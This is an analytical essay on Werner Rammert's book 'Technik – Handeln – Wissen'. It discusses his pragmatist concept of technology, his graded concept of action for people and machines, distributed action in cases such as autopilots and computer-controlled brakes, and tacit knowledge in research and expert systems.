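# Werner Rammert's "Technik – Handeln – Wissen" and its pragmatist theory of technology

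## The book and its concept of technology

*Technik – Handeln – Wissen* ("Technology – Action – Knowledge") is a collection of thirteen essays in which the Berlin sociologist Werner Rammert treats technology as part of social life rather than an outside force acting on it. He works from American pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that explains meaning, knowledge and tools by what people do with them in concrete situations. The first edition came out in Wiesbaden in 2007. For the 312-page second edition of June 2016, Rammert (2016) only corrected errors, made light updates and added a short summary to the start of each chapter.

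Four of the essays deal with technology, four with action and five with knowledge. Rammert wrote them at different times and for different occasions. Chapter 1 shares its title with a 2006 working paper, *Technik, Handeln und Sozialstruktur* ("Technology, Action and Social Structure"), and he wrote the chapter "Technik und Handeln" with the sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. In the preface, Rammert describes the book as preparatory work for another. He writes that it shows what one can gain from pragmatism, but that it is not a closed theory and cannot yet supply a pragmatist sociology of technology. Some looseness between the essays is therefore to be expected, including in their concept of technology.

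Rammert criticizes his fellow sociologists, who have long built their theories around action and, to a lesser extent, knowledge, while leaving technology to a specialism. In Chapter 1 he responds with examples from an ordinary morning. Waking another person is a social act, but most adults now leave it to a device that combines clockwork, a buzzer and a time setting. Rammert remarks that only small children and lovers still wake to somebody's touch or voice. The alarm clock makes sense only where people divide their work and have to turn up at set hours. The shower depends on pipes, pumps and a waterworks, and it comes with a bill. The car's dependence on garages, insurers and filling stations becomes apparent when it fails to start.

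### Dewey's view of technology

Among the pragmatists, the American philosopher John Dewey matters most for this part of the book. In the English article *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference* (1999), an earlier counterpart of the book's third chapter, Rammert adopts Dewey's idea of technology as an "active productive skill", a phrase from the Dewey scholar Larry Hickman. On this view, technology includes every means people use to control what changes between the beginning and end of a concrete course of experience. It does not exist or have a function outside its use.

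Rammert uses the aeroplane as an example. The technology of flight came about as people tinkered and experimented, producing fixed relations between things: design schemes, preferred combinations of materials, and rules for pilots. Rising air, the shape of a wing and the wish to fly were not enough. For the same reason, Rammert argues, inquiry should not start with an intending subject on one side and a passive object on the other. "Who is the subject in an atomic plant?" he asks. In the preface, he draws from Dewey the general lesson that it becomes clear only in the situation who acts, what has an effect, and to whom or what observers should attribute it. The second part of the book builds on this idea, drawing also on Dewey's fellow pragmatist George Herbert Mead.

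There is decent evidence that people's use of a technology determines much of what it becomes. Rammert (2007), in *Technografie trifft Theorie* ("Technography Meets Theory"), a working paper on close observation of people and machines, reports how Germans used home computers before the internet spread. Some used them to learn or draw graphics, a rock band coordinated its playing, and pigeon fanciers kept records of flights and breeding. Rammert concludes that computers are what people make of them, within the machines' limits. A study by Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch describes an earlier example, in which American farmers jacked up their cars and ran farm machinery off the axles.

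The cases show that designers do not determine a machine's purpose, but they do not show that a technology exists only in use. The farmers could find a new use for the axle only because it already turned. Dewey's thesis is easier to defend as a claim about what makes a thing a technology than as a claim about whether the thing exists.

### Between determinism and constructivism

Sociologists who did study technology had mostly taken one of two approaches. Technological determinists took machines as given and asked what they do to society, for instance whether they relieve workers or alienate them. Social constructivists asked how society shapes machines. In their best-known case, the bicycle, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how sporting riders, everyday riders and women wanted different things from it. They explained the winning design by how these groups and their engineers settled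 the dispute rather than by technical superiority.

Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion* ("Technology in Action"), argues that both approaches fall short. Determinists attribute too much independence to technology from the outset and end up describing it as fate. Constructivists attribute all the independence to people, so they overestimate how far ethical limits or political decisions can steer a technical system, and they overlook the resistance of artefacts. Both approaches treat technology and society as separate from the start. In the book, Rammert calls his alternative "Technopragmatismus". It focuses on the practices by which people produce technical forms, and on the exchanges between people and objects that settle into lasting arrangements.

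In office work, new machines came with large changes in who did the work and in how much prestige and influence it carried. A century ago a male clerk wrote letters with pen and ink. Fifty years later many female secretaries typed them, and by the time of the book a data-processing clerk was entering internet orders into a form on a screen. Rammert sees these changes as society's responses to technical possibilities, responses that vary with interests and power.

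A moderate determinist could accept most of this, because people cannot respond to a possibility that does not yet exist. The determinist and Rammert differ more clearly on method. The determinist may be satisfied with comparing jobs before and after a machine is introduced, while on Rammert's view the researcher must observe how people used the machine and ask whether they could have used it differently.

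### Why the usual contrasts fail

Observing how people handle technology requires knowing what counts as technology. Philosophers have usually defined it by what it is not, and Rammert discusses four such contrasts in the 1999 article.

The oldest contrast is between technology and nature. Artefacts need a competent maker, whereas nature organises itself. But scientists form their picture of nature with experiments and instruments, so the concept of nature already depends on the artefacts it was supposed to exclude. The contrast with life sets the spontaneous organism against the regulated mechanism, but biotechnologists now fabricate organisms. The contrast with culture sets meaning against blind rule-following. Against this, Rammert cites the later Wittgenstein, for whom even mathematical logic rests on language games, and conversation analysts, who found formal rules in small talk. Technology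 is also hard to separate from society, because hardly any political decision is now made without telephone calls, documents and data processing, and engineers build social ideas into their machines.

Rammert infers that one can "deconstruct" all these differences and should stop defining technology by them. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that technical things occur on both sides of each distinction. Mixed cases do not abolish a distinction, and a mouse that is both alive and engineered is puzzling only to someone who can still tell the living from the engineered. But the weaker conclusion is enough for Rammert's purpose, because it gives him a reason to look for a form that can occur in organisms, language and social life as well as in machines.

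### Technicization

German has no verb for doing something technically, so Rammert uses the noun technicization (*Technisierung*). In the book, he defines it as the skilled practice of putting elements, events or movements into schematic relations, so that a given influence has a necessary consequence. An action, a natural process or a sequence of signs is technicized when it follows a fixed scheme that repeatedly and reliably produces the expected effect.

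The 1999 article traces the word's history. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience from within), used it in his late work for a kind of loss, in which scientists become more efficient by learning to follow formulae but no longer grasp the formulae's meaning. Hans Blumenberg, a later German philosopher, thought this loss unavoidable, because people cannot create new worlds without risking some estrangement from the familiar one. He also thought that phenomenology, being a method itself, is part of the process Husserl deplored.

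Rammert sides with Blumenberg. He keeps Husserl's description of a technicized relation as one that works independently of the communication of meaning, but drops Husserl's verdict that something has gone wrong. An algorithm computes without knowledge of the context, a printer prints a text regardless of its moral content, and a trained sharpshooter can kill on command without weighing the reasons for and against. The sharpshooter example shows that the ambivalence is real, because the release from meaning that makes long division easy can also make killing easy. In the book, too, Rammert refers to Blumenberg when he describes technical practice as increasing effect while giving up meaning.

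Rammert treats technicization as a matter of degree. In his account, greater technicization means more reliability, tighter coupling between elements, less dependence on context and more efficient control. People increase it by isolating and simplifying causal relations, by repeating them or building them into matter, and by enclosing the result in a "black box" that users need not open. The degree matters in practice because designers often have to decide how much of a process to automate and how much room to leave for people to intervene.

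The concept also lacks a scale for measuring how technicized something is, and Rammert's four marks need not rise together. According to Rammert, computer programs have the most precise coupling of all, but people must go to great lengths to fit a program's inputs and outputs to its surroundings. It is unclear whether such a program is more technicized than a hammer overall or only in one respect.

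### What holds a technology together

The 1999 article names three kinds of relation that together make up a technology: causal relations, relations of use and relations of evaluation.

Causal relations connect objects so that a given input leads to an expected output. In the article's account, these relations prevent society from shaping a technology in any way it likes, but people have to work to establish them. The sociologist Harry Collins studied attempts to rebuild a laser in new places and found that plans and materials were not enough. Success also required the practical experience of at least one member of the original team. Relations of use determine what a technology means through how people actually use it, regardless of what its inventor intended.

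Rammert borrows the idea of an archive from the art theorist Boris Groys to explain how technologies are evaluated. Critics first called cubist painting primitive, but it ranked among the masterpieces after collectors and museums had acquired it. Similarly, a local technical practice joins the recognised state of the art once inventors show it at fairs, engineers teach it, patent offices protect it or factories mass-produce it. Rammert needs a mechanism like this because he denies that there are universal criteria for judging one technology superior to another.

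The denial is more plausible for whole technologies, which people value for many different reasons, than for narrow tasks, where one can compare two pumps by litres per minute. The archive's role in the argument is also unclear. In one passage, it merely makes an existing technical practice legitimate. In another, technology emerges only when some memory or archive preserves it, so cracking nuts with a stone remains an incident if nobody marks and repeats the technique. The definition at the end of the conceptual part of chapter 1 requires less. There Rammert counts as technology all the effective connections that people have creatively and artificially set up in society, provided that these reliably and lastingly produce desired effects through their form, functioning and fixation in some medium.

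### Form, medium and the three carriers

A "medium" here consists of loosely coupled elements that easily take on a shape, and a "form" is a tight coupling of such elements. The term therefore covers more than press or television. The idea goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote about it in 1926, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann made it part of his general theory. Sand on a beach, for example, is loose enough to take any footprint. A good medium for technology must also keep its shape, so cement is better than sand for building, and wax or paper is better for writing. Whether a material is a medium depends on what people are using it for.

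Rammert wants to replace the traditional pair of means and end, which is used to describe what a device is for, with the pair of form and medium. Using the new pair, one can describe what scheme is at work and what holds it in place, and ask what changes when the same scheme moves from one material to another.

In the book he distinguishes three carrier media (*Trägermedien*): human bodies, physical things and signs. Each has its own process of technicization, and Rammert sets technical examples beside non-technical ones:

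| Carrier medium | Process | Technical | Not technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | Habituation | Drill, revue dance, dissection technique | Strolling, play, aimless snipping |
| Physical things | Mechanization | Machine tool, oil refinery, cancer-prone laboratory mouse | Jean Tinguely's machine art, rubbish |
| Signs | Algorithmization | Rhyme scheme, text-editing program, genetic code | Poem, free speech, scribble |

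Habituation (*Habitualisierung*) breaks movements into simple elements, removes what is unnecessary and trains the combination until people perform it almost without awareness. Trainers have drilled shovelers and revue dancers this way. It is an imperfect technology, because bodies never repeat movements as dependably as machines do and the routine falters when people start to think about it. But it is highly flexible, so a surgeon whose routine fails can go back to improvising at once.

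Mechanization (*Mechanisierung*) transfers such schemes to things. Lathes and drills, for example, took over simplified operations in working materials. Things repeat operations exactly and without tiring, they last, and one standard part can replace another, as in a car with its thousands of compatible components. But people lose the ability to change course. Rammert points out how hard it is to alter a production line, let alone the whole development path of cars with combustion engines.

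Algorithmization (*Algorithmisierung*) breaks instructions down into the simplest unambiguous commands. It is much older than the computer, since adding numbers in columns is one example. Signs do not wear out, and Rammert notes that programs spread quickly and cost little to change. However, fitting them to the world around them takes work.

The three-part scheme is a useful corrective because most people think first of machines when they hear the word technology. The builders of the pyramids had only levers, rollers and inclined planes, which explain very little of how the pyramids were built. Their achievement lay in the organised division of labour, for which the historian Lewis Mumford coined the name "megamachine". This required planning sketches and written administration.

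### The laboratory mouse

In practice the three media nearly always occur together, in what Rammert calls a sociotechnical constellation (*soziotechnische Konstellation*). His most instructive case is the Onko-Maus, a mouse that researchers equip with a cancer gene for experiments. In the 1999 article he describes the genetically engineered laboratory mouse as both spontaneous organic life and a controlled, patentable structure.

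The table classifies the mouse as a physical thing, which is reasonable because the gene gives it a disposition that researchers can rely on. But a mouse with a tumour is not yet an experiment. In the whole experimental system, Rammert finds trained techniques of handling and dissection in the bodies of the staff, physical things (the dissecting instruments, the sequence analysers and the mice), and signs (genetic codes and images of gene sequences). The tissue would be useless without trained staff, and nobody could tell which gene the mouse carries without the codes. The expected effect, a usable result about cancer, comes from the combination.

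Rammert prefers "constellation" to "system" or "network" because the parts keep realigning. In an operating theatre, practised grips, devices and control programs normally work together in a routine. When something goes wrong, Rammert reports, the staff improvise, bypass a device or reprogram a sequence, creating a new arrangement that suits the emergency. The mouse laboratory presumably works the same way, although he only lists its parts and does not describe what happens to them in a breakdown.

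### Is the concept too broad?

Rammert's concept of technology includes drill, refineries, mice and rhyme schemes, so it may seem to cover everything. Rammert recognizes this danger and warns against the French thinker Jacques Ellul's extension of technology to all means and methods of reaching a goal, because it blurs the line between the technical and the non-technical.

Rammert's own definition excludes much that Ellul would include. Talking a friend out of a bad decision is a means to an end, but it follows no fixed scheme and may well fail. The same is true of most bargaining and of anything people improvise once and never repeat. In the table, for example, dissecting is paired with aimless snipping, which can involve the same hands and scissors but follows no scheme.

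Other entries are hard to classify. The genetic code existed for billions of years before anyone set up anything creatively or artificially, so it can count as technology only if the entry means the notation that geneticists write and manipulate. The Swiss sculptor Tinguely built machines whose motors turn and whose parts clatter much as he intended. They presumably belong in the right-hand column because they do no useful work, but that reason casts doubt on the placement of the revue, whose product is entertainment. The same fourteen lines can be a poem and have a rhyme scheme, which fits the idea of degrees better than a table with two columns.

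Greetings, which are not in the table, are a harder test of the concept. Saying "good morning" is habitual, repeatable and fairly sure to bring the expected reply. If that makes it a technology, then much of social life is technology too. The best defence is the 1999 article's condition that a technicized relation works independently of the communication of meaning, since people answer a greeting because they understand it. But this condition also seems to exclude the revue, which pleases its audience through what people see in it, and the rhyme scheme, which works on readers who hear the rhymes.

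Both cases fit the concept if one chooses the effect carefully. Drill reliably produces a line of legs that rise together, and the rhyme scheme reliably produces matching line endings, whether or not anyone enjoys them. On this reading the concept is usable and narrower than Ellul's, but only after the analyst has specified the effect, since the same dance is technical with respect to the line of legs but not the applause.

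## How people and machines act together

Chapter 6 starts from a long tradition of thought that places human action in a realm of freedom and technology in a realm of necessity. In *Technik und Handeln*, the 2002 version of the chapter, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer sum up this tradition in one sentence, "People act, machines only function", and dispute both halves of it.

Against the first half, they argue that people act less freely and less often alone than they like to believe. Biologists from Darwin to Wilson showed how far heredity and environment restrict behaviour. Psychologists from Freud to Skinner pointed to unconscious drives and mere reactions, and sociologists from Marx to Merton found that social structures largely arise without anyone intending them. In *Where the action is*, an English paper from the year after the book, Rammert (2008) even suggests that only five percent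 of human activities involve reflected intentions. He does not explain how to count activities, so the figure means little more than that such activities are few.

The argument against the second half is based on what machines could do by about 2000. The first industrial robots repeated a fixed program, and the next generation chose a suitable one from a stored set. Later, service robots could move through busy rooms, avoid obstacles and drive to a charging station when their batteries ran low. Software agents, programs that carry out a task for somebody without instructions for every step, could search databases, book the cheapest trip and pay the bill.

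The argument from machines is stronger than the argument from habit. Sociologists already knew that people often act from habit. Max Weber, who defined action by the meaning the actor attaches to it, had treated dull habit as a borderline case. The examples of machines show that the word "function" is too broad, since it covers both a bell pull and a robot that finds its way round a chair, which have little in common. Neither argument shows that a machine acts as a person does, and Rammert says plainly in the 2003 essay that he does not claim this. He claims that social actions can result from the contributions of people and machines together. For example, paying out money is part of a social action whether a clerk or a cash machine does it.

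Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's stronger objection is methodological. Defining action as the conscious, intended behaviour of humans settles whether machines can act before anyone has examined one. They want a concept that lets researchers find out, case by case, what people and machines each contribute.

### Meaning between participants

Because such a concept cannot start inside a single mind, Rammert turns to George Herbert Mead, for whom meaning arises when participants exchange gestures. His example in the 2008 paper is a twinkling eye, which may be a reflex or an invitation. If the other person winks back and the first person laughs, the two are flirting. If the first person looks away instead of laughing, they were still flirting, but the first person does not want to continue. If both look away in embarrassment, they are treating the twinkle as a nervous condition. An observer therefore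 has to see three acts to know what the first one meant.

Rammert extends this to machines through a less familiar part of Mead's work, on physical objects. Children learn to take the role of a mother or sister, and then do something similar with things, exploring how heavy they are and how they push back or move unexpectedly. Adults face a comparable puzzle when a sign blinks on a computer screen, which may be a fault, a prompt to continue writing or a trace of spyware.

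The comparison works well for how people make sense of machines, but it is less clear whether machines help make the meaning. For Mead, a gesture becomes a significant symbol when it calls up the same response in the person who makes it as in the other person. A flickering sign does not call up that response in the machine that displays it. Rammert avoids this problem by studying only the observable exchange, which leaves open what the machine contributes to the meaning.

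Rammert cites the German sociologist Hans Joas on Mead's view of objects. In his own theory of the creativity of action, Joas argues that people seldom fix a goal and then look for the means. They mostly follow habits, and when a habit fails they try something else and may discover only then what they want. Rammert similarly describes people as switching from routine to reflection when a problem comes up. If goals take shape while people handle things, a machine can be more than a means to a goal fixed beforehand, because it helps determine what the action becomes.

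### Action, interaction and interactivity

Chapter 5 sorts technical activity by what it is directed towards. In *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, an earlier version of the chapter, Rammert (2002) speaks of technology in action (*Aktion*) when it operates on its surroundings. Any drill does that, and he concedes that in such cases the word adds nothing to "operating". The term becomes useful once a device can select from several courses of action, like a service robot that plans its own route.

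Rammert uses "interaction" (*Interaktion*) for the relation between technical units only when they can adjust to one another and change their behaviour based on earlier experience. Mechanical terms are enough to describe a spring and the clockwork it drives. Examples of interaction include robots that pass a football back and forth and multi-agent systems, in which hundreds or thousands of software agents pass on tasks, swap roles and stop working with agents that performed badly before. In 2008 he renamed this relation "intra-activity" and kept "interaction" for people.

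Rammert calls the relation between people and objects interactivity (*Interaktivität*) and grades it in three steps. In the first, a person simply uses an object, as a carpenter uses a hammer. In the second, a person gives a machine instructions, as the operator of a programmable plant does, shutting it down with a command instead of a switch. In the third, the relation becomes fully interactive because a program asks for details, determines for itself how to carry out the task and builds a model of the user. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist, does not reach the third step because it only worked the user's key words into prepared sentences.

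A system is on the top step if it can depart from the user's expectations. A beginner and an engineer who knows the code expect different things, so the same program could be interactive for one and a mere instrument for the other. The degree of interactivity therefore depends on the user as well as the machine, which suits a theory about relations.

### Three levels of action

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer propose a graded concept of action (*gradualisierter Handlungsbegriff*) for comparing people and machines. They take its criteria from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who treated them as aspects of one concept. They turn these aspects into separate levels, openly going against his intention. They argue that not every aspect matters in every situation where behaviour counts as action.

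| Level | Criterion | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Bringing about a change | A brief disturbance | A lasting change in how people act |
| Contingency | Being able to do otherwise | Selecting from a few given options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Intentional terms serve to control or interpret the behaviour | Somebody ascribes simple dispositions | Complex intentional terms guide and coordinate the behaviour |

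At a bank, the lowest level is usually enough. A clerk and a cash machine both count out the notes, and the customer has no reason to care which of them does it. It matters when the customer suddenly wants a smaller sum in small notes, because the clerk can oblige while the simple machine carries on with its program. More advanced machines reach the middle level by coping with changed wishes or several currencies. Being able to do otherwise also makes behaviour harder to predict, and game developers exploit this. Players of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* could reportedly hardly tell program-controlled opponents from human ones.

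The levels come with a fairness rule that if people count as acting merely because they bring about a change, machines should not have to meet a higher standard. This rule is sensible and prevents the common trick of comparing a machine's routine operation with a person's most thoughtful action.

The top level is defined more loosely than it first appears. Giddens required that actors can normally explain what they do if asked. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer require only that intentional terms serve to control *or* interpret the behaviour. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that one can consistently describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. A thermostat also switches between two given options, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put the if-else structure of software at the bottom of the middle level. Taken literally, their definitions may just allow a thermostat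 to count as top-level. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would surely reject this, since they call intentional descriptions of such simple devices rather pointless. But then a description must also be useful, which the definition does not mention.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Their main candidate for the top level is the BDI agent (for "belief, desire, intention"), a kind of software agent that researchers developed in the 1990s. Its programmers label stored information as beliefs, goals or commitments, and the label determines how the program treats the information. The program keeps a goal until it reaches the goal or finds it unreachable, and keeps a commitment until it meets the commitment or the partner releases it. It can also report its goals to other agents or to people, and include theirs in its calculations.

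Intentional terms such as "belief" and "desire" define how a BDI agent's algorithms work, whereas saying that a chess program wants to win is only a convenient description. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer therefore conclude that a BDI agent really can act intentionally, at least in the sense that it controls and communicates its behaviour in such terms, though only within narrow and largely predefined subjects.

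The claim depends heavily on the qualification "at least in the sense". A programmer could rename the beliefs "list A" and the goals "list B", and the agent would run as before. Its rules for keeping and dropping goals must therefore be what sets it apart. These rules resemble what people do when they intend something, and that resemblance is a better argument for the third level than the vocabulary is.

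The authors also argue that in ordinary life, too, people infer one another's intentions from outward signs, because nobody can observe them directly. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills held that motives are the terms in which people interpret conduct, and that these terms vary between epochs. Lawyers have also changed who counts as able to act. They extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies, and a company can be found guilty under English and American criminal law.

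People also extend social habits to machines with little prompting. In experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, participants criticised a computer more gently when they entered their evaluation into that computer than when they used another one. They also found a computer more helpful if a symbol marked it as part of their own team, although the rival team's computer behaved identically. According to Reeves and Nass, this happens automatically, so the results are weak evidence of what the participants believed about computers.

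Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer replace the question of whether machines can act with the question of which machines a society treats as fellow actors, in what contexts and with what consequences. They do not think people can change these conventions at will. A sceptic will still object that a whole society can be mistaken about what a machine is doing. If attribution makes behaviour an action, it is hard to say what the mistake would be. I think this is the weakest part of the theory, and the two lower levels do not depend on it.

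### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Asked who flies a plane, most people would name the pilot. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept this answer but find it equally correct to name the airline or the tour operator. They use the example to explain distributed action (*verteiltes Handeln*), which has three senses.

An action can be spread over several acts, several actors and different kinds of agent. Flying tourists to Tenerife includes moving the controls, radioing positions, booking seats and renting airport slots. Rammert also includes earlier acts, such as training the crew and laying out the air routes. Several actors take part, as a co-pilot enters coordinates, an air traffic controller corrects the altitude and the airline sets the route. The agents also differ in kind, because the autopilot program flies long stretches and automatic systems help with navigation, spacing and landing.

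Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer count only two dimensions because they treat many acts and many actors together. Separating acts from actors is helpful because one person can carry out many acts alone, and two people can lift a table in a single act.

They insist that researchers can observe how action is distributed between people and technology. Researchers can establish how far a pilot can interrupt an automatic sequence, and how far a program can correct a pilot's error. After accidents, investigators analyse flight recorders, and courts divide responsibility much more finely than into human and technical failure. This is good evidence that the distribution is more than a sociologist's way of speaking. The software is still not a responsible party, so its share of the blame falls on whoever built, maintained or operated it.

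Rammert also asks how the parts of a distributed action fit together. Engineers have usually divided work into specialised steps and integrated them from above, as in a ship's chain of command. He contrasts this with units that work in parallel and coordinate as they go, within a fixed frame. His best example is the psychologist Edwin Hutchins's study of a navigation team that brought an American warship into San Diego harbour after its navigation system had failed. Some took bearings while others plotted, counted and corrected, and step by step they developed a working arrangement without a plan. Rammert expects such arrangements to be more robust and flexible than rigid ones. The example supports this only in part, because a naval crew can rely on its training and ranks when it improvises.

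### The brake that filters a command

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe a smaller case, the computer-controlled car brake. In an older car, pressure on the pedal passes directly to the wheels. Here, the on-board computer interrupts the driver's command. Within hundredths of a second, it determines the speed, the weight of the car and the friction at all four wheels, and then issues a new command that prevents a skid, so the driver no longer controls the braking alone.

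The authors do not place the parts of this brake on their three levels. The classification in this table applies their definitions, but it is not theirs:

| Contributor | Contribution | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Presses the pedal in order to stop, and could have steered aside | Intentionality |
| Hydraulics and brake discs | Slow the wheels | Causality |
| Brake program | Varies the force with speed, weight and friction | Contingency, low degree |
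| Icy road | Reduces the grip of the tyres | Causality |
| Engineers | Decided beforehand that avoiding a skid matters more than following the pedal | Intentionality |

Two of these entries are open to dispute. A driver who stamps on the pedal in fright may do so by reflex, and would then be acting on the lowest level while the program acts on the middle one. The graded concept easily accommodates this result, but the sentence about people and machines rules it out. The program's entry is uncertain because the authors write that the computer filters the command with the intention (*Absicht*) of preventing a skid, which, taken literally, would put the program on the third level. It seems more natural to ascribe the intention to the engineers, whom Rammert elsewhere tells readers to keep in mind behind any such system.

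In 2008, Rammert ranked brakes on a separate five-step scale for technical objects: passive, semi-active, re-active, pro-active and co-operative. A purely mechanical brake is passive, adding a motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it re-active. The brakes of high-speed trains are pro-active because they start by themselves after monitoring critical data, and they become co-operative when the systems at different wheels communicate. He also lists car stabilization as pro-active. He writes that the vocabulary of agency brings no new insight on the first two or even three steps. That limit is useful, but the scale has no place for the driver, so it cannot replace the three levels.

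### Traffic and surveillance

Chapter 7 applies the theory to traffic. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer conclude that the intelligence in driving arises from the interactivity of the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings. They make the same point about a person who looks something up with a computer and Google, a unit they compare to a person with an encyclopedia. The designer's task is then to find the best way to distribute activities among driver, vehicle, electronics, programs and navigation services.

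Rammert sees two prejudices that hinder a good division of activity between people and machines. Engineers tend to automate human intervention away, while critics of technology want people to have as many chances to intervene as possible. Against the critics, he jokingly asks the reader to imagine an emergency-landing brake in an aeroplane. His point is fair, but the theory does not determine the right division, so somebody still has to weigh performance against risk in each case.

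In the title of Chapter 8, *Gestörter Blickwechsel durch Videoüberwachung?*, Rammert (2002) asks whether video surveillance disturbs the exchange of glances. The subtitle refers to ambivalences and asymmetries in sociotechnical orders of observation. Mead's three acts suggest one such asymmetry. Two people who look at each other in the street can each see how the other responds, but a passer-by under a camera makes the first gesture without seeing the response, and so cannot correct a misunderstanding with a third gesture.

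The 2008 paper describes a system in the City of London that combines cameras with pattern recognition software, databases and programs that send out payment notices. Rammert observes that the same work would otherwise need many police officers and office staff, yet he ascribes only "very simple dispositions" to the system. The case shows that a constellation can have large effects even when none of its technical parts has much agency, so the levels of agency do not measure power.

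### Cars without drivers

In 2002, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also wrote that developers were testing autopilots for driverless cars only as experiments, and predicted that the future of these systems lay in adapting them to the human driver. By 2026, companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were carrying paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The forecast has held up for most private cars, whose systems still assist a driver, but it was wrong about where automated driving was heading.

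The theory of distributed action still applies to driverless taxis. Many contributors share in the ride, including the passenger who names the destination, the driving program, the sensors, the operating company and other road users. The driving program also ranks higher within the middle level than the brake does, because it continually selects among manoeuvres. Because the theory treats the distribution of action as an empirical question, it can describe cars with and without drivers equally well, but it did not help predict which of the two would come.

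Driverless taxis do weaken one broader claim. The authors presented the cooperative car as part of a trend in which developers in many fields were turning from perfecting automatic processes to adjusting people and machines to each other. The developers of driverless taxis are instead perfecting the automatic process and removing the driver, whom the brake still had to accommodate.

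## Knowledge, research and innovation

In the preface, Rammert describes knowledge as the competence to do something skilfully. He objects that people still treat it as a compact good that can be transported and stored, a "container" idea that he says information technology has strengthened. He writes that knowledge is not located in heads, books or databases and can be understood only in relation to practical action and to constellations of bodies, things and signs.

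*The Governance of Knowledge, Limited* (Rammert 2002), an English paper close to the book's last chapter, uses patents to explain the difference between information and knowledge. A written patent claim is a package of information, and it becomes knowledge only if people or organisations know how to use it. Rammert takes the terms "the known" and "the knowing" from Dewey and his co-author Arthur Bentley, and he thinks the two belong together.

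Rammert's main evidence is Harry Collins's finding that British laboratories could not copy the TEA laser, a pulsed gas laser, from plans alone. *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik* (Rammert 2000), an earlier version of Chapter 9, adds that the experienced person needed could be a former assistant or guest who had spent a long period with the original developers. Collins concluded that science spreads by "enculturation", in which people learn by sharing a practice, rather than by an "algorithmic model", in which written statements are enough.

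The study is strong evidence against the idea that books and databases contain knowledge. It is weaker evidence against the idea that heads do, because the guest did carry something from one laboratory to the next. Rammert can reply that the skill shows only with the equipment, but a cyclist still knows how to ride while their bicycle is being repaired. It is therefore easier to defend the view that knowledge is an ability people keep when they are not using it than the view that it exists only in a working constellation.

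### Nature in the laboratory

Chapter 4 applies this view to research. In its title, Rammert calls nature a product of "experimental interactivity" (*experimentelle Interaktivität*) rather than a fixed fact or a contingent construct. He follows one natural object from its investigation to its technical control. Rammert presents pragmatism as an alternative to both realism and constructivism. A realist would say that the object had its properties before anyone studied it, while a constructivist would say that scientists' conventions settle what counts as a fact about it.

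Rammert takes from Dewey the idea that researchers learn about things by intervening in them. He develops it with the work of the sociologist Andrew Pickering, who compared research to a mangle, a device with rollers for wringing laundry. The 1999 article describes how researchers start with an intention and try out an arrangement of objects. When the objects resist, the researchers change the arrangement, adjust their aims and try again. Pickering calls this back-and-forth a "dance of agency". Scientists write down a simple cause-and-effect formula only after this process has changed both the relations between the objects and the researchers' aims. This would explain why plans were not enough to rebuild the laser, since they left out the adjustments.

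Rammert also denies that experiments fail because somebody has missed or violated objective material conditions, but his account does not need this denial. Granite is an obstacle to a tunnel builder and an advantage to a mason, so whether it resists depends on the project, as he says. But it is equally hard for both, and without some such property it would be a mystery why certain arrangements never work, however patiently people adjust them. A moderate realist could accept experimental interactivity as a description of how people find out about nature. The word "product" fits granite less accurately than it fits things that researchers make and stabilise, such as the cancer mouse.

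### What people know without saying it

Chapter 9 deals with non-explicit knowledge (*nicht-explizites Wissen*), which people show in skilled practice but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Rammert starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi pointed out that people recognise a face without being able to list the features they recognise it by, and concluded that we know more than we can tell. He also argued, more strongly, that an attempt to formalise all knowledge and exclude everything tacit defeats itself.

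Rammert finds the same theme of unspoken knowledge throughout sociology. Mead described two boxers who must tell a blow from a feint by anticipating each other's reactions, which they learn by boxing. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel had interviewers keep asking people to explain the ordinary words in their answers, until the respondents despaired or lost their tempers. Bettina Heintz found at a research institute that even mathematicians check proofs using background knowledge that nobody spells out completely. Because people cannot report such knowledge in a standard interview, Rammert recommends that researchers take part in a practice, disturb it deliberately or film it.

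The philosopher Stephen Turner dismissed tacit knowledge as a "catchall for that which we do not yet understand". Rammert notes that defenders of practice theory vehemently rejected this, but he does not go into the dispute. His own survey gives Turner some support. It lists more than two dozen pairs of terms, and its non-explicit column includes rules of thumb, bodily skill, style and the inexpressible, which have little in common. People can write down a rule of thumb, but no description of swimming will keep a beginner afloat. Rammert partly answers the objection by separating cognitive, bodily and social aspects from a fourth, emergence. He illustrates emergence with good prose style, which builds on the rules of grammar but cannot be derived from them.

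### Expert systems and societies of agents

Programmers faced this problem when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field such as diagnosing heart disease. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had objected that only beginners follow explicit rules, while experts rely on experience and a feel for what is right. In case studies that Rammert published with colleagues in 1998, the builders adopted some of the experts' rules, redefined others and added their own.

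The finished system worked only if it left the experts enough of their unwritten rules, gave users room to try out new ways of working, and did not expose a rule that conflicted with legitimate practice. Rammert gives the example of staff who intuitively moved the index cards of prominent patients forward. They could do this quietly for years, but a program would have to state it as a rule.

Machines can do some things that people cannot put into words. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of spray-painting a chair, which takes tacit skill but which a machine can copy. They thought machines could not perform actions that people must keep adapting to new social situations, such as cycling in traffic. The driverless taxis of 2026 make that example hard to defend. Collins also argued that machines work because people make up for the machines' weaknesses. That point has held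 up better, since the companies operating the taxis still choose where they may drive and help when one gets stuck.

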